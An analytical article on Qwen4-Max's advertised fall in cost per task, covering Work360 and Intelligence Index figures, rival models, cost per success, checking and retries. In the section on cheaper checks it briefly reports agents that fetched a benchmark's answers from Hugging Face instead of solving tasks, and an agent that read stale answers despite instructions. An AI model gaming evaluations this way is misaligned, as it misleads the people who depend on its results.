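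The three numbers describe a classification of work, not the size of the test. Alibaba may have written one task for each specialism, or several, or none for some of them. Neither 杨 nor TechNode reports how many tasks there are, how Alibaba grades the results, which tools the model can use, or how many times it attempts each task.

The grading matters because professional work seldom has a single correct answer. A legal memo or a production plan needs a judge, which could be a specialist or another AI model. The meaning of the score is also unclear, since a 50 could mean that the model completed half of the tasks or that its work earned half marks on average.

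Repeated runs matter because an agent can complete a task in a few steps on one attempt and take many on the next. Cost is unlikely to have stopped Alibaba from repeating the test. With one task per specialism, a full run would cost about $3,200 on Qwen3.8-Max and $1,200 on Qwen4-Max at the reported averages.

Outsiders cannot rerun Work360 because they do not have its tasks or grading rules. They can only check whether Alibaba's figures agree with each other and with its price lists.

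### Scores and token use

Qwen4-Max did better than its predecessor on Work360 and used fewer tokens. 杨 gives the scores and token cuts in the table, along with Alibaba's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks.

| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work360 score | 47.74 | 52.69 | +4.95 points |
| Work360 tokens, Xhigh effort | – | – | about −24% |
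| Work360 tokens, High effort | – | – | about −35% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 tokens, Xhigh effort | – | – | about −48% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 tokens, High effort | – | – | about −49% |

The higher score is stronger evidence of a better model if the test has more tasks, but the number of tasks is missing. If each task is marked pass or fail, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 2.6 points with 721 tasks, so a lead of 4.95 points would be good but not conclusive evidence. With 200 tasks, the standard error would be 5 points, about as large as the lead. Partial marks and task-by-task comparison of the models would each reduce this noise.

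The fall in cost is better supported, because part of it follows from the price list. Even if Qwen4-Max had used as many tokens as Qwen3.8-Max, its tasks would have cost at least 25 percent less.

杨 writes that the token cuts apply "at equal performance", although the two scores differ by almost five points. Alibaba probably compared the models on the same tasks at the same effort setting, and meant that Qwen4-Max used fewer tokens without doing worse. That fits TechNode, which reports that the model uses fewer tokens "on comparable tasks", and PyTorchKR, which describes the cuts simply as fewer tokens per task.

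The phrase could also have a stricter meaning, that Alibaba plotted each model's score against its token use and compared their token use at equal scores. Qwen4-Max would then have needed 24 to 35 percent fewer tokens to reach a score the older model had reached, and probably more tokens than that to reach 52.69. This reading is less likely, because 杨 gives a separate cut for each effort setting. If it is right, fewer tokens explain less of the cost reduction than the estimates below suggest, and lower prices explain more.

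On Work360, token use fell more at High effort than at Xhigh between Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, so switching from Xhigh to High now saves a larger share of tokens. The ratio of tokens used at High to tokens used at Xhigh is about 14 percent lower on Qwen4-Max. On Terminal-Bench, token use fell by almost the same proportion at both settings, so the relative saving has hardly changed.

The launch reports compare Qwen4-Max's cost per Work360 task only with Qwen3.8-Max's, not with any rival's. Alibaba did compare its model's quality with competitors'. PyTorchKR counts 16 benchmarks in the launch post. Qwen4-Max came first on four, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12.

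### Why reports give 58, 60 and 62 percent

The figures differ mainly because Alibaba priced the test in two currencies.

| Currency | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Fall | Yuan per dollar, old / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan | 26.58 | 11.16 | 58% | 6.00 / 6.68 |
| US dollars | $4.43 | $1.67 | 62% | |

TechNode and 杨 report the yuan amounts, and PyTorchKR reports the dollar amounts. The gap arises because Alibaba cut its prices more internationally than in China. A change in the market exchange rate does not explain it, because both pairs of costs come from the same launch.

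The yuan prices confirm this. Qwen3.8-Max's input and output prices in Beijing are six times its dollar prices, while Qwen4-Max's are 6.67 times. *阿里Qwen4正式发布 单任务平均费用大降6成* (杨, 2026), by a different reporter with the same surname, gives Qwen4-Max's cached input price in China as 0.5 yuan, which is also 6.67 times the dollar price of $0.075.

These ratios match those of the task costs, so the yuan costs are based on Beijing list prices. At Alibaba Cloud's higher yuan list prices for Singapore, the old task would have cost about 33 yuan.

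The match also implies two details that the reports leave out. The first is the old yuan price of cached input, which must have been about six times the dollar price because cached input was a large part of the old bill. For the implicit cache, at $0.25, that is 1.5 yuan, so the cached price fell by about 67 percent in Beijing, compared with 70 percent internationally. The second is that the task costs seem to include little or nothing for tools such as web search, unless Alibaba's tool prices happen to have the same ratios.

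Alibaba uses more than one exchange rate to convert its prices. In August it cut the Chinese prices of Qwen3.8-Flash to 0.8 yuan for input and 2.7 yuan for output, according to 每日经济新闻's *阿里云：对Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价进行下调* (2026). In November, ModelIndex.ai's *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the same model at $0.15 and $0.47. If the August prices still applied, the implied rates were 5.3 yuan to the dollar for input and 5.7 for output.

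The cost fell 58 percent for Beijing customers and 62 percent for international ones because international customers no longer pay a surcharge. On Qwen3.8-Max, a Beijing customer paid 26.58 yuan, or $3.97 at the market rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, which was about 10 percent less than an international customer paid for the same work. On Qwen4-Max, both pay the same price of 11.16 yuan, or $1.67.

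Many reports gave neither pair of amounts. Techkoll's *Alibaba gör Qwen4-Max allmänt tillgänglig med lägre uppgiftskostnad och cyberspärrar* (2026) notes that the South China Morning Post's headline gave a 60 percent fall, while TechNode gave 58 percent. Sixty is a fair rounding of either number. 一水 uses "over 60 percent", which is correct only for international prices. The DoNews article by 杨 has "over 60 percent" in its headline but 58 percent in its text, so the headline overstates the saving for readers who pay Beijing prices.

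Some reports also dropped the name of the test. The Shanghai Securities News article that gives the cached price says only that the average cost per task fell by 60 percent compared with the previous model. On 30 November, DoNews' *阿里Qwen4-Max API输出速度提升至100+ tokens/s，价格不变* (2026), a machine-written brief, likewise reported a fall of "over 60 percent" in overall task costs. It also reported that Alibaba had raised the model's output speed to more than 100 tokens per second without changing the prices. Faster output does not reduce the number of tokens used, so the upgrade should not save customers any more money.

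### Separating prices from token use

The cost of a Work360 task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, which is 0.377 of its old level. To estimate how much of that fall came from prices, let *s* be the share of the old bill spent on cached input. The rest, 1 − *s*, was spent on fresh input and output.

With unchanged token use, the November price cuts reduce the cost of fresh input and output to 0.75 of its old level and the cost of cached input, at implicit-cache prices, to 0.30. If Qwen4-Max also uses *t* times as many tokens of every kind, then:

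**new cost / old cost = *t* × [0.75 × (1 − *s*) + 0.30 × *s*] = *t* × (0.75 − 0.45*s*)**

The part in brackets is the effect of prices alone, and *t* is the effect of token use alone. With the reported token cuts, *t* is 0.65 at High effort and 0.76 at Xhigh. Setting the whole expression equal to 0.377 then gives *s*.

| | High effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Token factor, *t* | 0.65 | 0.76 |
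| Cached input as a share of the old bill, *s* | 38% | 56% |
| Fall from lower prices alone | 42% | 50% |
| Fall from fewer tokens alone | 35% | 24% |
| Cost at new prices with old token use | $2.57 | $2.20 |
| Cost at old prices with new token use | $2.88 | $3.37 |

These are estimates, not figures that Alibaba has published. At High effort, lower prices reduce the bill to 58 percent of its old size, and lower token use cuts that by another 35 percent, leaving 37.7 percent of the original bill. The two cuts, 42 and 35 percent, do not add up to the total fall of about 62 percent because the second applies to an already smaller bill.

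The share of the saving credited to the price cuts and to lower token use depends on which change is counted first. At High effort, the price cuts account for $1.86 of the $2.76 saving if they are applied to the old token use, but only $1.21 if token use has already fallen. Averaging the two results credits the price cuts with 56 percent of the saving. The same calculation for Xhigh gives 71 percent.

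Both values of *s* are plausible for long agent tasks. On Qwen3.8-Max, cached input made up 57 percent of the bill for the 40-step task described earlier, close to the Xhigh estimate. In the Kimi K3 runs that Smékal measured, the share was about 35 percent, close to the High estimate, although Kimi K3 has different prices.

The estimates also give an idea of how long the tasks are. If cached input makes up 38 to 56 percent of the $4.43 cost per task, then at $0.25 per million tokens each task reads between 6.7 and 10 million cached tokens. The 40-step example would need about 80 steps to read 10 million.

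The yuan costs do not narrow the range. For every price, the ratio of new to old is 10/9 times as large in Beijing as it is internationally. The yuan equation is therefore the dollar equation with both sides multiplied by 10/9, and it gives the same *s*. Lower prices alone would have cut the bill by less for Beijing customers, by 35 percent at High or 45 percent at Xhigh.

Alibaba's changes to the model may have contributed to both effects. Qwen4-Max uses sparse attention, which could help explain the deep cut in the cached price. According to PyTorchKR, three of every four layers compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size, as they did in Qwen3.8-Max. The fourth layer used to attend to all the earlier text but now selects only the relevant blocks. Sparse attention does not by itself shorten the model's reasoning or reduce the number of steps, so those reductions more likely come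 from training, which the Shanghai Securities News article credits together with the new architecture.

### How sensitive the estimate is

The weakest assumption is that every kind of token fell by the same proportion. Taking fewer steps reduces cached input by a larger percentage than output. In a long task, taking 24 percent fewer steps reduces output by 24 percent and cached input by about 42 percent.

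Lower prices alone would have cut the bill by between 39 and 54 percent. The estimate depends partly on whether the reported token cuts refer to output or to all tokens, which the launch reports do not specify. If they refer to output, and the model reduced it by taking fewer steps, the figure is 39 to 47 percent. If they refer to all tokens, most of which are cached input, output fell by less than the reported cuts and the figure is 50 to 54 percent.

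The choice of cache mode matters less. With the explicit cache, whose old price was $0.17, cached input would have had to make up 55 percent of the old bill at High effort or 82 percent at Xhigh. The 82 percent figure is hard to believe, because even an 80-step version of the earlier example reaches only 61 percent. But the effect of prices would still be 42 or 50 percent, because it depends on 0.377 divided by *t*, not on *s*.

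None of the launch reports gives the effort setting for the $4.43 and $1.67 costs, which is a larger source of doubt. 一水 mentions the 35 percent token cut at High and the fall in cost in the same sentence but does not connect them. PyTorchKR places the costs next to the whole range of 24 to 35 percent. Qwen3.8-Max runs at Xhigh by default, which is a weak reason to prefer the Xhigh column. An average over both settings would fall between the two columns.

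Alibaba could also have run the old model at Xhigh and the new one at High. Token use would then have fallen by more than 35 percent, and prices alone would explain a fall of less than 42 percent. Part of the saving would have come from the lower setting, which customers could have chosen on Qwen3.8-Max too.

### The same formula for other workloads

Customers can apply the formula to their own bills. The table shows how much an international customer would save by moving to Qwen4-Max, depending on the cached share of the old bill and the drop in token use.

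| Cached share of old bill | No change in tokens | 24% fewer tokens | 35% fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 43% | 51% |
| 20% | 34% | 50% | 57% |
| 40% | 43% | 57% | 63% |
| 60% | 52% | 64% | 69% |
| 80% | 61% | 70% | 75% |

A customer whose bill is 80 percent cached input would save about 60 percent even if Qwen4-Max used as many tokens as before. A customer who uses no cache would save less than 60 percent even with the larger of the two Work360 token cuts.

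The cost per task may have fallen even further for command-line work. If cached input made up the same share of the bill on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as it does in the estimates for Work360, Alibaba's token cuts on that test would lower the cost per task by 70 to 74 percent. Alibaba could probably have advertised a larger saving by choosing that test.

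## Outside measurements after the release

Nobody outside Alibaba can rerun Work360, but Artificial Analysis ran both Qwen models on its own tests. The average task on its Intelligence Index cost $10.02 on Qwen3.8-Max and $3.27 on Qwen4-Max, as 一水 reported on 17 November. That is a 67 percent fall, compared with 62 percent for dollar costs on Work360.

### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

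Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on 27 October, about three weeks before Qwen4-Max became generally available. The index combines nine evaluations, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes as follows:

| Evaluation | Type of work | Tasks | Runs of each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office work that ends in finished files | 91 | 1 | 15% |
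| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long PDF documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research on the command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 5 | 10% |
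| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard questions on knowledge and reasoning | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

The model can use tools in all of these evaluations except GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. The six with tools contain a fifth of the tasks but carry 70 percent of the weight.

Artificial Analysis calls its cost per task a weighted average, and the weights are most likely the ones in the table. If so, one AA-Briefcase task counts as much as 33 factual questions, which makes the average much higher than if every task counted equally. Artificial Analysis reports that Qwen3.8-Max generated 151 million output tokens on the whole index. That is at most about 29,000 tokens per task, while the weighted average is about 171,000. The $10.02 is therefore closer to the price of a long agent job than to the price of a typical question in the test.

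Artificial Analysis also accounts for caching in the cost. It breaks the cost down by type of token and lists a "cache discount" of 88 percent for Qwen3.8-Max. The tests seem to use the implicit cache, whose price of $0.25 is 87.5 percent below the input price. The explicit cache's price of $0.17 is about 92 percent below it.

Caching makes a large difference to the cost because Qwen3.8-Max also processed 14.6 billion input tokens, almost 97 for each output token. At list prices, the output cost $906. The input would have cost $29,200 with no caching and $3,650 if every token had come from the cache. Output would have been 3 percent of the bill with no caching and 20 percent with full caching.

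The index has two advantages over Work360 as evidence. Artificial Analysis publishes the index's weights and task counts, and 60 percent of the index uses private questions or answers, so a developer cannot easily train a model on them. But the tests are mainly in English, and Chinese text may split into tokens differently, so the result is a weaker guide for customers who work in Chinese.

### The results for the two Qwen models

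一水 gives the scores, total costs and output tokens in the table. The costs of output and input follow from the list prices.

| Per Intelligence Index task | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 34 | 43 | +9 points |
| Total cost | $10.02 | $3.27 | −67% |
| Output tokens | 171,000 | 105,000 | −39% |
| Cost of output | $1.03 | $0.47 | −54% |
| Cost of input | $8.99 | $2.80 | −69% |

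Input therefore made up 90 percent of the old bill and 86 percent of the new one. Schock reports that Artificial Analysis puts the share at 85 to 90 percent, so the published figures are consistent.

Of the $6.75 saved on each task, $6.20 came from input. 一水 attributes the saving to both the price cut and a drop in output tokens, but 66,000 output tokens cost only 40 cents at the old price. Using fewer output tokens saves more indirectly, by shortening the input of later steps.

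Artificial Analysis seems to have used the September snapshot, qwen3.8-max-0902, as its baseline. Its page for the snapshot lists a cost of $10.03, within a cent of the figure in the November reports. The page also lists an average of 43.3 minutes per task, which Artificial Analysis calculates by dividing output tokens by output speed. At the listed 66 tokens per second, this is about 171,000 tokens, the same as in 一水's report. The 67 percent figure therefore excludes any saving customers had already received in September, while Alibaba's Work360 figure may include it.

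The firm has since made small changes to the index. The snapshot's score of 34 and cost of $10.03 are from version 5.0.2, which uses Terminal-Bench 4.1 instead of 4.0. The revision could not have affected the comparison much unless it changed Qwen4-Max's results much more than its predecessor's.

The effort setting is a larger uncertainty, because neither 一水 nor Schock reports it for the two Qwen models. If Artificial Analysis ran the old model at a higher setting than the new one, part of the 67 percent comes from that difference.

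### How much of the saving came from prices

The formula used for Work360 can also separate the effect of lower prices from that of lower token use here. Output tokens fell to 61 percent of their old level and the cost fell to 33 percent. If input fell by the same proportion as output, cached input made up about 49 percent of the old bill, within the 38 to 56 percent range found for Work360. In that case, lower prices alone would have cut the bill by 47 percent, and lower token use alone by 39 percent.

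The assumption about input matters because input was 90 percent of the bill and the reports give only the fall in output. Input could easily have fallen further. Cached input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so if Qwen4-Max wrote less because it took fewer steps, cached input would have fallen by about 62 percent. Cached input would then have been 39 percent of the old bill, and lower prices alone would have cut the bill by 42 percent.

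The token totals for the whole index give another estimate. At 97 input tokens for each output token, a task with 171,000 output tokens would have about 16.5 million input tokens. For those to cost $8.99, about 83 percent must have come from the cache. Cached input would then have been 34 percent of the old bill, and the effect of prices alone would be 40 percent. This estimate is probably too low because the weighted average gives more weight to agent tasks, which tend to have more input per output token than the index as a whole.

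| Assumption | Cached input as a share of the old bill | Fall from lower prices alone | Share of the saving credited to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input fell as much as output | 49% | 47% | 56% |
| The model took fewer steps | 39% | 42% | 46% |
| Same input-to-output ratio as the whole index | 34% | 40% | 46% |

The last column averages the two orders of counting, as in the Work360 estimate. Lower prices explain about half of the saving on the Intelligence Index, compared with an estimated 56 to 71 percent on Work360. The rest came from lower token use, or possibly from better caching. All three estimates assume that the cache worked equally well for both models, which Alibaba does not guarantee for implicit hits.

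The measured 39 percent fall in output tokens also supports Alibaba's claim that the new model uses fewer tokens. The fall is between the cuts 杨 reported for Work360 (24 to 35 percent) and Terminal-Bench (48 to 49 percent).

### Rivals' scores and costs

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 12 points higher than Qwen4-Max and costs 61 percent less per task.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
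| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | $3.68 |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 | $3.27 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34 | $10.02 |

The figures for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are from the index's October launch. They seem to have changed little by mid-November, when Schock reported the same score and cost for GPT-6.1 Sol and 一水 reported a score one point higher for Claude Opus 5.5. "Max" is the effort setting. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, cost $0.96 per task in October and was among the ten highest-scoring models in the comparison.

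Qwen3.8-Max cost almost exactly as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5 but scored 24 points lower. Much of the 67 percent fall therefore corrected a cost per task that was very high for the quality of the work.

Qwen4-Max's advantage in list prices shrinks when the comparison is per task:

| Rival | Qwen4-Max's output price as a share of the rival's | Qwen4-Max's cost per task as a share of the rival's |
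|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | less than 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 25% | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | less than 50% | 89% |

The gap is widest for GPT-6 Astra. Output makes up a seventh of Qwen4-Max's bill, so the low output price has a limited effect. A buyer who chose Qwen4-Max over GPT-6 Astra based on list prices would expect to save more than 90 percent but would save 48 percent on this test.

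The American models could match Qwen4-Max's score even more cheaply at lower effort settings. GPT-6.1 Sol's score varies by 20 points between low and max effort, so it scores about 35 at low effort. A setting in between should reach about 43 points for less than $1.27. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort for $0.98 and 58 at max for $10.04. If its score rises by the same amount each time the cost doubles, it would reach 43 points at about $2.20, a third less than Qwen4-Max costs. That is a rough guess, and there may be no setting at that point.

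Qwen4-Max compares better with Kimi K3.1 Pro, its closest Chinese rival in the table. It costs 11 percent less and scores three points lower. Most of that gap comes from command-line work, where Schock gives Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 67 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 48 percent for Qwen4-Max. The test makes up 10 percent of the index, so the 19-point difference accounts for 1.9 of the three points. Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably worth the extra 41 cents to a buyer who needs a command-line agent, but the two models are close on other work.

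### The same model on different tests

In August, Artificial Analysis put the cost of a task on Qwen3.8-Max at about $1.13. In November the figure was about $10, almost nine times as high, although Alibaba had not changed the model's prices. Most of the increase probably came from the new test, though the September snapshot may also have used more tokens than the August model.

The August index, version 4.1.1, also had nine evaluations, which Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists. By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised all nine. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* records some of these changes. Version 4.3, released on 7 September, replaced a test of banking customer service with AutomationBench-AA and moved to a new version of Terminal-Bench. Version 5 then removed three more evaluations, including SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and added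 FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science.

The remaining evaluations became harder or longer. For example, the new version of CritPt leaves out 30 physics problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. It also gives the model a tool for running code, so an attempt can now take many steps. Qwen3.8-Max's score fell from 58 to 34 over the same period.

Costs from different versions of the index therefore cannot show whether a model has become cheaper. The cost per task fell by two thirds from Qwen3.8-Max to Qwen4-Max when both were measured on the same version, but comparing Qwen3.8-Max's $1.13 in August with Qwen4-Max's $3.27 in November would suggest that it had nearly tripled.

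Vals AI, another independent tester, runs its own evaluations and reports cost, speed and token use along with scores, according to its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Schock describes the company's Vals Index as covering finance, law and tax. A chart in TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) shows Qwen4-Max in 11th place on that index, with 63.20 percent accuracy and a cost of $9.33. If that is the average cost per test, it is nearly three times the cost per task on the Intelligence Index.

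The models' relative positions also differ between the Vals Index and the Intelligence Index. On the Vals Index, Qwen4-Max is slightly ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro (62.52 percent) and level with the 63.13 percent that Vals AI listed for GPT-6 Astra in October, although GPT-6 Astra leads it by 14 points on the Intelligence Index. Qwen4-Max may therefore be better value for financial and legal work than its Intelligence Index score suggests. Without the rivals' costs on the same test, it is unclear whether Qwen4-Max is the cheapest model at that level.

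Vals AI's results do not provide a second measurement of the fall in cost, because its *Qwen 3.8 Max* lists only token prices under "Avg. Cost" for the older model. It reports that the older model had an accuracy of 56.52 percent and took 213 minutes, compared with about 65 minutes for Qwen4-Max. The 70 percent drop in time is consistent with lower token use, but faster output could also explain it.

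一水 also describes a test by a user who asked Qwen4-Max and Claude Opus 5.5 to recreate a scene from *Toy Story* in 3D blocks. By the user's figures, Qwen4-Max cost about an eleventh as much, compared with a third as much on the Intelligence Index. One prompt is weak evidence, especially without a score for the quality of the two scenes. But a larger cost advantage is plausible for this kind of task, because if a model writes a long program from a short request, most of the cost is for output, and Qwen4-Max's output costs about a quarter as much per token. To cost an eleventh as much in total, it would also have had to write only about a third as many tokens.

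## What an average cost per task leaves out

Unlike a price list, an average cost per task combines token prices with token use and the number of steps. In August, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that tasks on Qwen3.8-Max cost about twice as much on average as on its predecessor, despite lower list prices.

The average cost per task covers only the API charge for one attempt, successful or not. A company that uses the model also pays people to check the work, and its tasks may differ from those in the test.

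### From cost per attempt to cost per success

A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, which cost $2. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines cost per success as the expected cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. This assumes attempts are independent. If a model never succeeds, its cost per success is infinite, however cheap its tokens are.

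Erol and colleagues calculated the cost of a correct answer for ten models, using a human expert's cost instead wherever it was lower. For adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer cost about 0.005 cents with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9 cents with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, about 400 times as much. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the reasoning model o3-mini was cheaper, at $2.03, than GPT-4o mini, a small model with cheap tokens, at $14.67.

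*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that benchmarks should report cost along with accuracy, because developers could otherwise raise their scores just by spending more on each task. Its successor, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), did this on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks at a total cost of about $40,000. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30 percent and o4-mini scored 27 percent at about a fifth of the cost, so each success cost about 4.5 times as much with GPT-5. Paying for more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the paper's comparisons.

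A buyer also has to find out whether each attempt succeeded. If checking costs the same for good and bad work, then:

**cost per success = (model cost + checking cost) / chance of success**

If a person paid $60 an hour spends 20 minutes checking each attempt, checking adds $20 to the cost. The Work360 average rises from $4.43 to $24.43 for Qwen3.8-Max and from $1.67 to $21.67 for Qwen4-Max, so the saving from using the newer model shrinks from 62 percent to 11 percent. With success rates of 48 percent for Qwen3.8-Max and 53 percent for Qwen4-Max, the saving per successful task, including checking, is larger, at 20 percent.

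| Checking cost per attempt | Qwen3.8-Max, per success | Qwen4-Max, per success | Fall per attempt | Fall per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $9.23 | $3.15 | 62% | 66% |
| $5 | $19.65 | $12.58 | 29% | 36% |
| $20 | $50.90 | $40.89 | 11% | 20% |
| $100 | $217.56 | $191.83 | 3% | 12% |

The checking costs and success rates in the table are illustrative. The rates are close to the two models' Work360 scores, but Alibaba has not said that a score is a success rate. In the table, checking quickly becomes the larger expense. Once checking costs more than about $25 per attempt, the five-point higher success rate saves more than the fall in the API charge.

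The cost of checking results favours more reliable models. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen4-Max scores 43 at $3.27 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at $10.04. If those scores were success rates, which they are not, Qwen4-Max would cost $7.60 per success without checking and Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $17.31. If checking added $20 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 would be slightly cheaper, at $52 per success compared with $54 for Qwen4-Max, despite an API charge three times as high.

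A company that already pays someone to check the work still saves $2.76 per attempt, or $27,600 over 10,000 attempts, but it should not expect its total costs, which include the checking, to fall by 60 percent.

### Cheaper checks and their risks

Software can do some of the checking. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight models as shopping assistants, using other AI models to play the customer and judge the results for $0.59 per trial. If checking a Work360 task cost that much, the total cost per attempt would fall by 55 percent, slightly less than the 60 percent fall in the API charge alone. Automated checking works well for programming because a test suite can run in seconds, but a legal memo or an investment report usually needs an expert reader.

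A check that passes bad work makes the cost per success look lower than it is. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Checking only whether the final answer was correct would not have exposed this. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, an error that could cost a customer far more than a failed attempt.

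*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. It keeps separate records of what the model proposed and what the tool executed, and recomputes the result independently. The tools enforce the important rules because an instruction in the prompt had not stopped an agent from reading stale answers. The checks also exposed mistakes by the task writers, after an agent's result disagreed with theirs.

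Some products need the user's attention more than once per task. According to 杨, Qwen4-Max's Live Delivery feature first produces a usable version, then extends it in response to the user's comments. This could prevent expensive misunderstandings, but every round takes the user's time and adds to the history the software resends.

### Why repeated attempts become more expensive

Dividing by an average success rate works poorly when some tasks are much harder than others. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90 percent chance of success and the other half 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the simple formula gives two attempts per success. But 90 percent of the tasks that fail in the first round are hard ones.

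If half the tasks have a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt and half have a 10 percent chance, a second attempt at the failed tasks raises completion from 50 to 59 percent. The cost per success rises from 2 to about 2.5 times the cost of an attempt. If every task had a 50 percent chance, the second attempt would raise completion to 75 percent and the cost per success would stay the same. A buyer who needs every task finished would pay for an average of 5.6 attempts per task in the mixed case (1.1 for easy tasks and 10 for hard ones), compared with two if every task had a 50 percent chance.

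Huang also measured the effect in recorded runs where GPT-5, using the agent software OpenHands, attempted 500 programming problems four times each. In the calculation, a failed task is restarted from the beginning until an attempt succeeds.

| Attempts allowed | Problems completed | Spending per problem | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $3.02 |
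| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $10.14 |

The average cost per success rose from $0.70 with one attempt to $1.32 with up to four, but the last few successes cost more than $10 each. A buyer who values a solved problem at $5 should allow at most two attempts. The increase depends on the type of work. Across four configurations on a customer-service benchmark, allowing four attempts typically raised the cost per success by only 24 percent.

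These figures exclude the cost of checking. At $20 per check, the first attempt would cost about $34 per success. The second would cost about $129 per additional success, because the reviewer would have to check 40 more attempts per hundred problems to gain six successes. Huang's retries start over without any information about what went wrong, so a reviewer who tells the agent what to fix could improve the second attempt's odds of success.

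Many companies would instead give a failed task to an employee. Suppose an employee does the task for $200, and the other assumptions stay the same. If Qwen3.8-Max attempts the task once and an employee takes over after a failure, the average cost is $128.43. With Qwen4-Max it is $115.67, which is 10 percent less. Of the $12.76 saved, $10 comes from the higher success rate and $2.76 from the lower cost per attempt.

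Failures also tend to cost more than successes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four coding agents on bugs that require changes in several places, and found that failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared 230 problems that all eight of their models solved with 100 that none did. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved problems, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep exploring and rereading because they cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task.

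A company whose tasks are harder than the vendor's will see more failures, and each failure costs more than a success. A developer can therefore lower the average cost per task by training a model to give up sooner. This would help customers as long as the model gave up only on tasks it would have failed.

### Variation between runs

The cost of the same task can vary widely between runs of the same agent. When Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times per model, the most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. In the expensive runs, agents went back to view and edit the same files more often.

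The extra spending bought little. Accuracy rose modestly between the cheapest and second-cheapest of the four runs, then levelled off.

Smékal measured the typical variation more precisely for Kimi K3. With the task description and effort setting fixed, the costs of repeated runs had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, about two thirds of runs cost between 75 and 134 percent of the typical amount. The most expensive of four such runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to what Bai and colleagues found. Changing the task description did not make the cost more predictable. The variation in dollars grew roughly in proportion to the average cost, so costs also vary by fewer dollars with a cheaper model or setting.

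Token use also varies between tasks. In the shopping test, the agents used an average of 417,000 tokens per trial, but the median was 146,000 for a general shopping trial, 135,000 for a grocery basket and 40,000 for a request that the agent should refuse. A minority of long conversations about grocery baskets raised the average.

The task costs behind Work360's average could be just as uneven. For example, 95 tasks at $1 and five at $14.40 also average $1.67, and the five expensive tasks would account for 43 percent of the bill. A buyer who tried 20 such tasks would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no expensive ones, and in that case would estimate the average at $1.

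The average is still the right figure for a large budget, since the total bill is the average multiplied by the number of tasks. Variation matters more to a company that runs a few dozen tasks a month or charges its own customers a fixed price. Such a company can limit spending on each task. In the example, a $5 limit would lower the average from $1.67 to $1.20 and leave at most five tasks in a hundred unfinished. Many of those would probably have failed anyway, since Bai and colleagues found lower accuracy on the problems that used the most tokens.

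### Short requests and other workloads

The 60 percent figure is least useful for short requests that share no text with earlier ones. Take a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 800 of output:

| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 input tokens | 0.40 cents | 0.30 cents |
| 800 output tokens | 0.48 cents | 0.36 cents |
| **Total** | **0.88 cents** | **0.66 cents** |

The saving is 25 percent, because EconoTimes reports the same percentage cut for input and output. The bill for a thousand requests falls from $8.80 to $6.60. The deep cut in the cached price doesn't affect this bill.

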